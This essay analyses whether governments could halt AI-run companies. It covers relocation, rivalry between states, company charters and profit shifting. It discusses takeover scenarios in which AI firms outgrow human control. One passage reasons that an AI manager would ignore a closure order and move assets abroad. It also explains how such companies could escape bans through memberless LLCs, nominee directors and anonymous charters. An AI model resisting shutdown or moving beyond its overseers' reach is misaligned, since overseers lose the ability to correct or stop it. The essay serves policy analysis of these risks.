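# Could any state halt an economy of AI-run companies? Relocation and rivalry between states

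## The claim that no single state could stop AI-run companies

An AI-run company is a firm in which AI systems manage the business and do most of the work, with little or no human direction. Several writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have imagined an economy made up largely of such firms, which people come to regret and then find they cannot stop. The obvious remedy would be a halt, in which one government, or several by agreement, orders the companies to cease operating or stops the AI development they depend on. Two of the usual reasons for doubting that a halt would work involve other states. The companies could move to a country that permits them, and a rival state might gain by refusing to join the halt, which would leave the halting state poorer, perhaps weaker, and no safer.

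The literature on AI supports both reasons mostly with short stories, which it presents as hypothetical. They are still worth considering because they can be compared with what firms and governments have done. Firms have long placed all or part of their business under whichever state's law suits them best, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage, and governments have long declined to sign agreements that would put them at a disadvantage. It helps first to identify what defeats the governments in each story, because the cause is not always the same.

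### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gave the name "production web" to a network of AI-run companies that trade mainly with one another and no longer need human input. His story begins with software that studies a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies make deals faster than the others and come to trade mainly among themselves, at first in materials, construction and utilities, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers. Their products are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can make a legal case that consumers have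 been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary to daily life to close. The companies go on to exhaust the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do, but the outcome is the same, because he thinks competition to produce drives it, whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler soon catches up. He adds that if you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going. Applied to states, the analogy becomes the claim that no single state could stop AI-run companies. It also hints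 that a joint halt might be easier than a solitary one.

In the version of the story that Critch labels 1c, the banks automate themselves to keep pace with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract more of the companies. These countries' output and export revenues boom, and their citizens enjoy more goods and services. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or "fall behind in significance".

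Critch's argument about competition between states is only two sentences long, and it shows less about a halt than it may seem to. The permissive countries in the story relax a duty to file reports, but none of them shelters companies that another country has tried to close. A reporting duty costs a firm a little every year, which the firm can weigh against the cost of moving. A halt takes away the whole business, so the firm has far more reason to leave, but a government willing to impose a halt also has far more reason to pursue the firm abroad and put pressure on any country that takes it in. Critch also doesn't describe companies leaving the strict countries. New firms might start in the permissive ones, or existing firms might expand there, and the boom would look the same.

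He also doesn't say how large the boom would be, though its size matters. If the strict country grows at 3% a year and the permissive country grows one percentage point faster, the strict one takes about seventy years to shrink to half its former size relative to its neighbour. With a gap of ten points it takes seven or eight years, and with a gap of thirty points less than three. Governments have tolerated one-point gaps for decades. A thirty-point gap would overwhelm most objections within a single term of office, and the story needs a gap closer to that size. One reader who reviewed Critch's post had a related doubt, that almost all of its scenarios assume a large part of the economy makes the most efficient change as soon as it can, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The doubt applies more strongly to countries, because they seldom cease to exist.

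Later in version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down. The governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown takes place. Foreign countries have no part in this failure, and a world government would face the same choice. Competition between states matters earlier in the story, when it removes the rules that might have kept people from becoming so dependent. In a much faster version, where the companies are software organisations trading in a digital currency, few people even want to stop them. The companies hand out houses, cars and yachts to soften opposition, and officials respond slowly to something that looks like good fortune. So anyone who solved the problem of rival states would still have to deal with dependence at home and people's liking for cheap goods.

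### The banned company and the race with China

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described much the same economy in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), five years before Critch. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars, then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, the chief executive with a business-running program and the shareholders with an automated fund. Finally he replaces the customers too, so that the batteries power trucks carrying raw materials to other automated firms. Alexander thinks governments would find such companies nearly impossible to regulate, because the existing frameworks for companies without managers are based on cryptocurrency and run on the cloud, across national borders.

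Alexander's example is a ride-sharing service. He observes that an app already does most of what Uber does, and that the offices and executives are there for marketing and public relations. If a government banned the company, somebody could write another app that takes payment in Bitcoin, keeps a small cut of each fare and uses that cut to pay anyone who lends it the processing power to run. The government could arrest the programmer, but Alexander argues that it could not destroy the new company without arresting every driver and passenger.

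This argument is strong for software but weak for taxis, because the drivers, cars and passengers all remain inside the country that imposed the ban, where the police can find them. Without arresting them all, the government could effectively stop the service by making driving for it risky enough that few people bothered, even if its code kept running on a server abroad. Alexander's reasoning fits better with another of his examples, an automated fund that takes in money and returns more of it some years later, since such a fund has no drivers or cars for the police to find. He does not expect an economy of AI-run companies to develop, because he thinks a superintelligent system would probably emerge inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build such an economy.

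In Paul Christiano's story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), rivalry with China is enough to keep the United States from shutting down its automated industry, without anyone needing to escape its control. Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), imagines machine-learning systems that run factories, warehouses and shipping and help to design weapons. American officials have no idea what a war would now look like. Their first priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, since a lag of even a few years might make the country irrelevant. As the factories become harder to understand, many people grow frightened. They could still close everything, or leave the new plants idle while experts work out what is happening inside. But a country that did this alone would be accepting "military irrelevance",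 and the government has machine-made forecasts of what would follow if China kept going. So the boom continues, and the United States strongly prefers safety rules that do not make it less competitive.

In Christiano's story, the Americans could shut the factories but are afraid to, whereas in Critch's, governments at the comparable moment are unable to. An agreement between Washington and Beijing, if it came in time and each side could verify the other's compliance, would therefore remove the obstacle in Christiano's story but not the civil war in Critch's. Christiano's world does have some treaties that prevent the worst abuses, though by then nobody understands how they work. He also warns that the story is not his forecast, since he expects the technical problem to be somewhat easier and society to cope with it less well.

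*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, generalizes the argument. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to take part. Once machines can replace the participants, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who do so eventually replace those who resist. Applied to states, this is Critch's "fall behind" argument again, but the paper adds pressure from within. Economic power shapes political decisions and the stories a culture tells about itself, and these in turn shift the economy further. Domestic politics may therefore turn against a state's attempt to resist well before any rival acts.

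The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but none that checks it. They leave out organised resistance, such as that of the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. They also assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have quite different institutions and already regulate AI differently. The objection is a fair reason to think it more likely that some state would at least attempt a halt, but a weaker reason to think the attempt would succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists"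 to form among people whose livelihoods depend on AI firms, and these are roughly the people who would oppose a halt in Critch's civil war. The differences between regimes would help companies escape a halt, because a company can only relocate to a more permissive country if states have different rules.

### Relocation and refusal

These stories involve two mechanisms, relocation and refusal, which call for different remedies. In relocation, a firm moves all or part of itself out of reach of the state that wants to stop it, which requires only one willing host, possibly a small one. In refusal, a government stays out of a halt, or leaves one, because it expects to gain wealth or military strength while others hold back. This can happen without any foreign company moving there. Alexander's ride-sharing service evades a ban without any government's help. Christiano's story involves only refusal,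 at least in the outcome American officials fear. Version 1c has some of each, since the permissive countries are trying to attract companies and the strict ones are afraid of being left behind.

A small state that hosts a relocated firm is exposed to pressure from its larger neighbours. They can tax what the firm sells them, close their banks to it, withhold equipment, or threaten the host government directly, and large states have done all of these things over matters much less serious than human extinction. Nobody can easily coerce a great power that refuses to halt, so the halting states have to persuade it, and they then need a way to check that it keeps its word. Relocation and rivalry can also reinforce each other, since a great power that refuses to join a halt is an excellent place to relocate to, with its own chips, its own engineers, a large market and an army.

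How easily a firm can relocate depends on which part of it has to move. If the country where Alexander's fully automated battery maker operates announced a halt, the company could quickly change its charter, the legal registration that creates it and determines which state's company law governs it. Replacing the charter with a foreign one takes only paperwork, and the robots can stay where they are. The company can move its profits almost as easily by selling its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then paying that subsidiary to use them. The earnings then appear abroad, while the batteries are still made at home.

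Compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI systems are trained and run, is harder to move than the programs themselves. The programs that manage the battery maker can cross a border over a cable in hours, but they can't run there without enough suitable chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. Only a few firms make the most advanced chips, so a would-be host cannot count on buying them. Factories take even longer to move. Somebody has to find a site, build on it, connect it to power and transport and bring suppliers within reach, which takes human builders years. The stories also tacitly assume that AI-run companies can build much faster than this. In the fast version of the production web, the companies begin construction on their mines and plants within six months of the first software release, and in Christiano's story new industrial centres spring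 up in thinly populated regions. If AI-run builders worked at that speed, factories would hold a company in place much less than they do now.

Customers hardly move, so a government can set conditions on selling to its residents, wherever the seller is registered or has its plant. This gives it real power over a battery maker that supplies car buyers, but that power weakens as the economy approaches the condition that Critch and Alexander describe, in which the companies sell mostly to one another. A firm whose customers are other AI-run companies can follow them abroad, and it would lose very little if a state barred it from selling to residents. Control over customers is therefore most effective early on, while people are still the main buyers.

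Whether a halt succeeds therefore depends on what the government forbids. If it withdraws the charters of AI-run companies, they will re-register abroad and little else will change. An order to switch off data centres or stop production lines affects facilities that take much longer to rebuild than a company takes to re-register.

### Measuring what a halt achieves

A short formula makes it possible to compare cases as different as a tax haven and a closed steelworks. Let *s* be the share of the world's AI-run production that takes place in the halting state. Let *L* be the leakage, the fraction of the stopped activity that reappears in other states because of the halt. If world production was 1 beforehand, the halting state removes *s* and the other states put back *sL*, which leaves 1 − *s* + *sL*. World production has therefore fallen by

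*s*(1 − *L*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state with 40% of the world's AI-run production orders a halt and 70% of what it stops reappears elsewhere. Of the 40 points removed, 28 come back, so the world total falls by 12%. If a coalition with 85% of production halts together and only 20% reappears elsewhere, 17 of the 85 points come back and the total falls by 68%.

The coalition does better because it covers more production and has less leakage. Had it covered 85% of production but still suffered leakage of 70%, the fall would have been 25.5%. Had the single state kept its 40% share but held leakage down to 20%, the fall would have been 32%. On these numbers, a state acting alone would gain more from reducing its leakage than from recruiting allies who leak as badly as it does. In practice the two go together, because every state that joins a halt is one fewer place for companies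 to move to. In the formula, relocation raises *L* and other states' refusal to join keeps *s* small, so a state that refuses and also takes in relocating companies does both. If everything that stops in one place starts up in another, *L* is 1 and the halt achieves nothing. *L* can even exceed 1 if the companies produce more in their new home than they did before, in which case the halt increases total production. Growth that the other states would have had anyway does not count as leakage, though in real cases it is often hard to tell the two apart.

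The formula leaves out time. If leakage reaches 70% over fifteen years rather than one, a government may have time to learn what it needs to know or to persuade others. If AI-run production outside the halt grows by 30% a year, it takes about six months to make up for a fall of 12% and a little over four years to make up for a fall of 68%. A halt of either size therefore causes a delay, and its value depends on what people do in that time.

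The formula also leaves out military advantage, which could make a halt unacceptable to any defence ministry even with no leakage. Suppose two rivals each have 40% of AI-run production and other states share the remaining 20%. If one rival halts and nothing leaks, AI-run production falls by 40%, the best result the formula allows for a state of that size. But the other rival now has two thirds of the AI-run production that remains, which is the situation Christiano's Americans fear.

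The formula also treats production in a refusing state as that state's gain, but in Critch's story the countries that boomed die along with everyone else. Whether a state gains by refusing depends on how much of the harm it suffers and whether its leaders foresee it. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges Kulveit and colleagues on this point, questioning how strong the pressure to "compete viciously" is compared with any leader's interest in not losing control altogether. It adds that if the alignment problem had been solved, leaders would have truthful and extremely capable AI advisers to warn them where they were heading. The essay concedes that this argument is much weaker if the AI systems are misaligned, because competition then makes the misalignment harder to deal with and leaders could not rely on their advisers to warn them.

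## Company charters: algorithmic entities and Argentina's 2026 bill

Re-registering abroad is the easiest way for a company to escape a government that wants to close it. A company also needs a charter to exist at all. Software is legally property, so it cannot own a warehouse, sign a lease or sue a customer who fails to pay. A chartered company can do all of these things, and anyone or anything that controls the company can do them through it. A government that wanted to halt AI-run companies might therefore start by refusing to charter them.

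In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that a ban on companies controlled by algorithms would fail. He says an algorithm can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and a company can quickly switch from one country's company law to another's. Governments don't know who controls the companies they have chartered, so they couldn't tell which ones to ban. And because governments compete to sell charters, a government that imposed a ban would mostly send the business elsewhere.

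LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a company in which an algorithm makes the decisions without any human taking part. A person may have written the program, as long as that person can no longer change it. This category is narrower than the AI-run company, which may keep a little human direction. LoPucki illustrates the value of a charter with a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. The program could collect its ransom in Bitcoin, but it would need an identity to rent premises, open a bank account or have goods delivered. A company would give it one lawfully, whereas inventing a human identity is a crime that someone may always discover.

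### Bayern's company with no members

The first step of LoPucki's argument builds on the work of Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) began by noting that trading programs already moved large sums, but only through accounts in the name of a person or a firm. Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, allowed a program to control wealth without such an account. In one of his examples, the software running a network of vending machines could pay people in Bitcoin to install and restock the machines.

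Such a program still has no legal standing. Bayern proposed to supply it through the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American business form. The owners of an LLC, known as its members, can settle how it runs in a private contract called an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
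2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members and an operating agreement that gives legal effect to the software's decisions.

The software would not need to be advanced. Bayern thinks a program that brokered cloud computing could run such a company with 2019 technology, provided it had some way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

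The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objected to the fourth step, arguing that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. LoPucki also doubts that the statutes Bayern relied on allow it. Bayern's second version avoids this problem. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but neither has a human member. LoPucki accepts that this version works.

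Bayern adds that the courts of a single American state would be enough, because other states leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it. He concedes that these companies would remain subject to ordinary regulation and to lawsuits to dissolve them, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes that make them possible.

### Where an algorithm may run a company

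Bayern thought the construction impossible for a corporation, the form most large businesses use, because corporation statutes call for a board of human beings. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute lets a corporation's founding document provide otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document gave it no board and made an LLC its manager. Delaware granted the charter and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017, Delaware's website still listed the company as in good standing. This is decent evidence that the registry will accept such filings, but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule if somebody challenged the arrangement. The company also had a law professor behind it rather than an algorithm.

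Outside the United States, the rules are stricter. LoPucki examined the common business form most hospitable to an algorithm in each of eight jurisdictions. All eight required a company to have an owner from the start, though the owner could be another company. The table gives his findings as of 2018, including whether companies could move in and out of each jurisdiction's company law.

| Jurisdiction and form | Humans the law requires | Can companies change their governing law? |
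|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Yes, by every route |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | None | Yes, but only by selling assets |
| United Kingdom company | One director | Yes, with limits on mergers outside Europe and treaty countries |
| China LLC | One director and one supervisor | No |
| Germany GmbH | One director | Yes, with limits on mergers outside Europe and treaty countries |
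| Japan LLC | One representative | No |
| India limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | Yes, some routes taking two steps |
| Switzerland LLC | One managing director | Yes |

Six of the eight therefore required at least one human. LoPucki thinks this would seldom hinder an algorithm, because the human can usually be an agent who follows instructions and whom the owner can replace at will. Nominee directors already lend their names to companies for a fee and do as the client says, and the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. LoPucki makes exceptions for Switzerland, where managing directors have duties they cannot delegate, and for China, where the supervisor serves a fixed three-year term.

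### Moving the charter and hiding the controller

A company can change its governing law in several ways. It can sell everything it owns to a new company in the chosen jurisdiction and then dissolve, or it can merge into the new company. Many jurisdictions also allow conversion, in which the same company continues under different law. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register with them while it still exists under its original law, so it already has a second legal home if the first jurisdiction becomes hostile.

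Delaware will form a company within an hour for $1,000, and elsewhere the fee can be as low as $70. Transferring an existing business may take longer, because a sale can trigger taxes and some assets are slow or expensive to reassign. But the delay is administrative, and a company could complete much of the transfer before a ban took effect.

An algorithm could also prepare for a ban by copying itself into several jurisdictions. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. A company with a copy in all ten would on average have one survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be about 65%, and with a hundred jurisdictions it would be above 99.9%. But the decisions would hardly be independent if large states pressed small ones to join the ban, and a serious attempt at a halt would probably involve such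 pressure.

A government that banned algorithmic control would then have to find the companies that broke the ban, which is LoPucki's third difficulty. Investigators look for a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Delaware asks for the name of whoever files the papers and an address where the company can receive legal documents. A hired service can provide both without knowing who the client is. Where governments keep shareholder lists, the listed shareholder is often another company in another country, whose own shareholders may also be companies.

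The political scientist J. C. Sharman and his colleagues tested how well firms that set up companies check their clients' identities. LoPucki reports that they sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Refusals made little difference, because an applicant needs only one firm to agree.

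### Delaware and the market for charters

LoPucki's fourth step explains why governments have not changed this. Delaware is a small state, and company fees and franchise taxes supplied 27% of its budget in 2004. Hundreds of national and local governments sell charters, and a buyer can choose among them almost regardless of where the business will operate. A legislature that adds a restriction may therefore lose fees without preventing what it forbids.

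American lawyers have argued for half a century about whether this competition does harm. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom, in which states attract managers by letting them neglect their shareholders. Ralph Winter, then a professor at Yale, replied three years later that investors would pay less for shares in a company under lax law, making it harder for its managers to raise money and easier for a rival to buy the company and dismiss them. He concluded that states would do better by offering law that investors liked. Roberta Romano developed this view in the 1990s and called the competition "the genius of American corporate law". LoPucki describes her side as dominant among academics, but he thinks the race leads to no meaningful regulation.

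Winter and Romano may well be right about shareholders, but that may be no comfort about AI-run companies. Their mechanism works because the people whom bad company law would hurt are the ones buying the shares, and they can demand a lower price. People who drink from a river polluted by an AI-run factory can't protect themselves this way, and an algorithmic entity of the kind LoPucki describes may have no outside shareholders. Romano also lends some support to LoPucki's conclusion by observing that, because firms can change their domicile, a rule of corporate law is truly mandatory only if all fifty states and the District of Columbia adopt it.

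LoPucki's case is weaker on what a ban would cost the governments that sell charters. Their existing customers are overwhelmingly companies that humans control, which would lose little from a rule against algorithmic control. But many would resent the disclosure needed to enforce it, because, LoPucki says, secrecy is the feature they value most. So Delaware would probably lose little revenue from the ban itself but might be reluctant to enforce it. The ban could become expensive if AI-run companies came to pay a large part of the fees, so it would face less opposition if it were passed early.

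### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". In the *Financial Times*, he described firms with no human staff, whose AI agents or robots would decide for themselves how to handle unpredictable situations. "We are open for business," he said. According to the broadcaster CNA, several legal experts said Argentina would be the first country to create a legal category for companies run by AI.

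The bill is less radical than the announcement. Its "automated company" would need a human administrator to oversee operations. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results, and the company would be liable for any damage its AI systems caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped to write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms. His example was supermarkets without cashiers, which are much less automated than a company without managers would be.

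A second form in the bill comes closer to Milei's description. It is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that keeps its records on a blockchain and whose members vote with digital tokens. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. But legal analyses of the draft found that it requires a human representative for any act that needs a person's signature, and a human promoter who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Token users would have to identify themselves. A spokesperson for the president's office told CNA that DAOs that want to remain anonymous could continue to operate outside the scheme, without its legal benefits.

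On LoPucki's reading, Delaware already allows more than Argentina is offering, so nobody would need Argentina's bill to set up a company without humans. The bill's appeal is certainty, since an entrepreneur could cite a statute about automated companies instead of relying on a professor's interpretation of a clause about boards. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad.

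The president's office said it wanted to attract investment by making Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction for the establishment of automated companies", which is the motive LoPucki would predict. It also said that no companies or investment commitments were yet connected to the bill, which was still before Congress in early July 2026. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, doubted that the bill alone would make Argentina an AI hub. She said that founders worry most about computing power, chips and energy, and that the most important factor was whether talented people went there. She thought light regulation might become more attractive as American and European rules tightened.

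The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that giving AI too much power might reduce corporate accountability. The human administrator partly answers this objection, but how well depends on what the administrator does. A person who supervised three automated companies might catch a dangerous decision, but if one person could hold the post in thousands of them, as some nominee directors do elsewhere, the supervision would be nominal. The promoter's unlimited liability is a more promising safeguard. Nominees lend their names for small fees because they expect the company to bear its own debts, and few would do so if they were personally liable. But the reported liability covers only obligations at formation, when a company has had little time to do any harm.

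### What a new charter leaves behind

A company that re-registers abroad leaves its factory, data centre and customers behind, so the government it is escaping can still act against it. LoPucki concedes that a government can seize assets within its territory and can require companies to obey its rules if they want to do business there, including selling to customers there. A ban on operating AI-run companies, wherever they were chartered, would therefore be harder to escape than a ban on chartering them.

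LoPucki replies that governments have generally not used these powers against foreign companies. They recognise the charter and defer to the company law of the place that issued it. Some do apply their own law to a foreign company that is really based in their territory. California has such a rule, and several European countries require a company to incorporate where its headquarters are. LoPucki thinks these rules would be useless against an algorithm, because they mostly govern relations among shareholders and directors, and an algorithmic entity either has none or has nominees who do as they are told.

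That is true of rules written to protect shareholders. A legislature worried about AI could instead require every company operating in the country to name a resident human with the power to shut it down. The more serious obstacles are constitutional and international. An American state may exclude foreign companies only if doing so does not interfere with interstate commerce. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a company chartered in Britain, even though the company intended to do all its business in Denmark and would avoid the Danish minimum capital requirement. Both limits apply to members of a larger union, and the United States Congress or the European Union as a whole would have much more freedom to act. LoPucki's argument is therefore stronger against a ban by Delaware or Denmark than against one by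 the United States or the European Union.

Bayern, defending his own construction, sees few dangers in a company with no humans, because software can already do nearly as much with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki answers that a human collaborator has scruples, friends and a body that the state can imprison, and is harder to copy than a program. Both points seem right. Requiring a named human would not stop many AI-run companies, because they could comply by keeping one human on the payroll, but it would give the police someone to arrest when a company ignored an order to close.

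Banks are another point of control. In an earlier experiment Sharman approached 54 company-formation firms in 22 countries. Seventeen were willing to form a company without independent confirmation of his identity, but only five of these would also provide a bank account without notarised identification. He bought two companies. The bank serving the first, a Seychelles company, required proof of his identity. The second, a Nevada corporation whose papers did not name him, opened an online account at one of the five largest American banks using a scanned driving licence with an old address. Banks therefore checked identity more strictly than registries did, but not reliably. A company could try to avoid banks by using Bitcoin, as Bayern suggested, but only with suppliers willing to accept it.

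Registers of beneficial owners would help both with checks by banks and with enforcing bans. The United States and 36 other members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, have agreed that authorities should be able to find out who controls a company. By the time LoPucki wrote, European Union countries had begun to require disclosure. In the United States, a bill had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and one forecast put the 2016 version's chance of passing at 1%. LoPucki called the 2017 version, the proposed Corporate Transparency Act, minimal because it would have required a name, an address and a document number that nobody had to verify.

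The forecast was too gloomy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a federal statute that requires certain businesses to report their beneficial owners. How much such a law helps depends on which businesses it covers. If it covered only companies formed abroad, for example, Delaware and Nevada could still charter companies with no record of who controlled them. Even a broad register would not expose every algorithm, because a company could enter a false name. But somebody would then have committed fraud, and investigators of ordinary financial crime report that front men usually confess when the police arrive.

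This history also suggests that large states can be havens themselves. LoPucki calls the United States the world's largest supplier of anonymous companies, and Sharman's group found that American formation firms were worse than any other country's at asking for proper identification. Sharman noted that some of the other places where he had found anonymous companies might since have changed their laws to close the gap. Other states would find it harder to press the United States into keeping a register than to press the Seychelles.

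### Registering AI-run companies instead of banning them

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, propose giving AI-run companies their own legal form. They worry that when an AI system does harm, nobody may be able to identify which one did it. They imagine a household in 2030 whose AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and enlists agents built by other firms. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

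Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its acts would have legal effect only if they carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems under it. Because the law would require identifiable owners, the authorities could trace any certified act to a person. Arbel told CNA that Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage" by welcoming AI businesses, and similarly suggested that its bill might benefit from giving AI agents a digital identity.

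The A-corp is also meant to be something the law can usefully punish. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power whatever its goals, and it would hold these through the company. The company's managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. Those that remained would behave as coherent agents and take care to avoid harming people, because paying damages would leave them less to spend on their goals. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to adopt the form voluntarily, and they also consider making it compulsory.

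A government considering a halt could use such a register to see how many AI-run companies there were and who owned them, and it might be able to cancel their certificates. But a compulsory register faces the same competition as any other charter, because another state could offer A-corps without requiring identifiable owners. The selection that Arbel and colleagues rely on also carries some danger. It would favour companies that were good at keeping and using resources, so after some years a government would be dealing with richer and better organised companies than the ones it first registered.

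The incentives would also be weakest when a government most needed them, which is when it ordered a company to close. The threat of damages can persuade an AI manager to take precautions, because the company keeps its other assets and can go on pursuing its goals. A closure order would leave the company nothing to pursue those goals with, so a manager that cared only about them would have no reason to obey. It would do better to spend the company's money on moving its assets abroad before the order took effect.

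## Profits: tax havens and the global minimum tax

A company can send much of its wealth abroad without moving any machinery. Multinationals have done this for decades to reduce their taxes, and the governments that lose the revenue have tried several ways to stop them. Since 2024 many of these governments have applied a minimum tax that other states can collect if a tax haven declines to. This is an unusually direct attempt to overcome a state's refusal to cooperate.

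### How profit moves on paper

Suppose the automated battery maker earns a profit of 100 in a country that taxes profits at 25%, and owes 25. It sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% rate, sells its patents to the subsidiary and then pays 60 a year to use them. Its taxable profit at home falls to 40, on which it owes 10, and the subsidiary owes 3 on the other 60. The group now pays 13 instead of 25.

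*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes two other methods. A group can set its internal prices to reduce its tax, for example by having the factory sell batteries cheaply to the haven subsidiary, which resells them at full price. The subsidiary can also lend the factory money, so that the interest payments shift profit from the factory to the subsidiary. The paper estimates that internal loans accounted for only about 15% of the profit that multinationals shifted in 2015. It lists algorithms, along with patents and trademarks, among the assets that groups move to havens, so an AI-run company whose main asset is software would be well placed to do the same.

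Tax authorities' main defence against profit shifting is the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in the same group to charge one another what they would charge an unrelated company. This is manageable for batteries, which unrelated companies buy every day, but much harder for a program that the group has never offered to anyone else. Early research suggests that stricter enforcement of the principle has mostly created more work for tax professionals, according to Gidron, Wier and Zucman in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*.

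### How much profit moves

Companies don't publish figures for shifted profit, so Tørsløv and colleagues inferred the amount from wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of pre-tax profit for every dollar of wages. Local firms in tax havens typically reported 30 to 40 cents, much the same as local firms elsewhere. The researchers assumed that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in each haven would earn as much per dollar of wages as local ones, and they counted anything above that as shifted. Across 41 havens, the excess came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profit multinationals made outside their home countries.

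Differences in machinery and other capital explained at most a tenth of foreign firms' higher profitability in havens. Research probably doesn't explain much of it either, since only 8% of the research staff of American multinationals' foreign subsidiaries worked there. When Tørsløv and colleagues made all their assumptions more cautious at once, their estimate fell to 22%, and when they made them all less cautious, it rose to 43%. A separate calculation, based on the unusually large royalties, fees and interest flowing into havens, gave $646 billion. Historical data also support their conclusion. In the 1960s and 1970s American-owned firms in havens were about as profitable as those elsewhere, but by 2015 they reported $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, against 46 cents for those elsewhere.

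The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected to an early version of the study, which had put the share at 40%. It argued in *“Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* that the study confused lawful competition between developed countries with evasion, and compared this to treating rich New Yorkers who move to Florida as if they had hidden their income in the Cayman Islands. The legal distinction is real, but the estimate concerns where profits appear, whether or not the arrangement is lawful. New Yorkers who move to Florida also live there, whereas most of the profit in these figures moved without the business that earned it.

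In the newest estimate, for 2023, Gidron and colleagues put the shifted profit at $1,038 billion, or 34% of foreign profits, up from 4% in 1975. Much of the rise came between 2010 and 2015, when the share went from roughly 22% to 36%. They suggest that the growth of the big American technology companies may explain it, but say the question needs more research.

Although 60% of the battery maker's profit has left the country, the leakage of production is zero, so an order to close the factory would work as well after the transfer as before it. The transfer could still mislead a government about what other countries were gaining. Shifted profit inflates a haven's recorded output and exports, and when Tørsløv and colleagues remove it, Ireland's trade surplus for 2015 becomes a deficit of 5.8% of GDP. Some of a boom like the one in Critch's permissive countries could therefore be shifted profit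 rather than added production, and a strict government would want to know how much before loosening its own rules.

### Why a very low rate pays

Small states have the strongest incentive to become tax havens because they lose little revenue from their own companies when they cut their tax rate. For example, a small island whose own companies earn 1 billion a year would collect 250 million at a 25% rate. If it cut the rate to 5% and attracted 20 billion of foreign profit, it would collect 1.05 billion, more than four times as much. A large country whose companies earn 500 billion would collect 25 billion instead of 125 billion after the same cut, and would need to attract 2,000 billion of foreign profit to make up the difference.

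The data fit this reasoning. Tørsløv and colleagues find that havens generally collect more corporate tax relative to national income than high-tax countries do. Malta, Puerto Rico, Ireland and Luxembourg got more than half of their corporate tax revenue from shifted profits. They estimate that the European Union lost 18% of its corporate tax revenue to profit shifting and the United States lost 14%.

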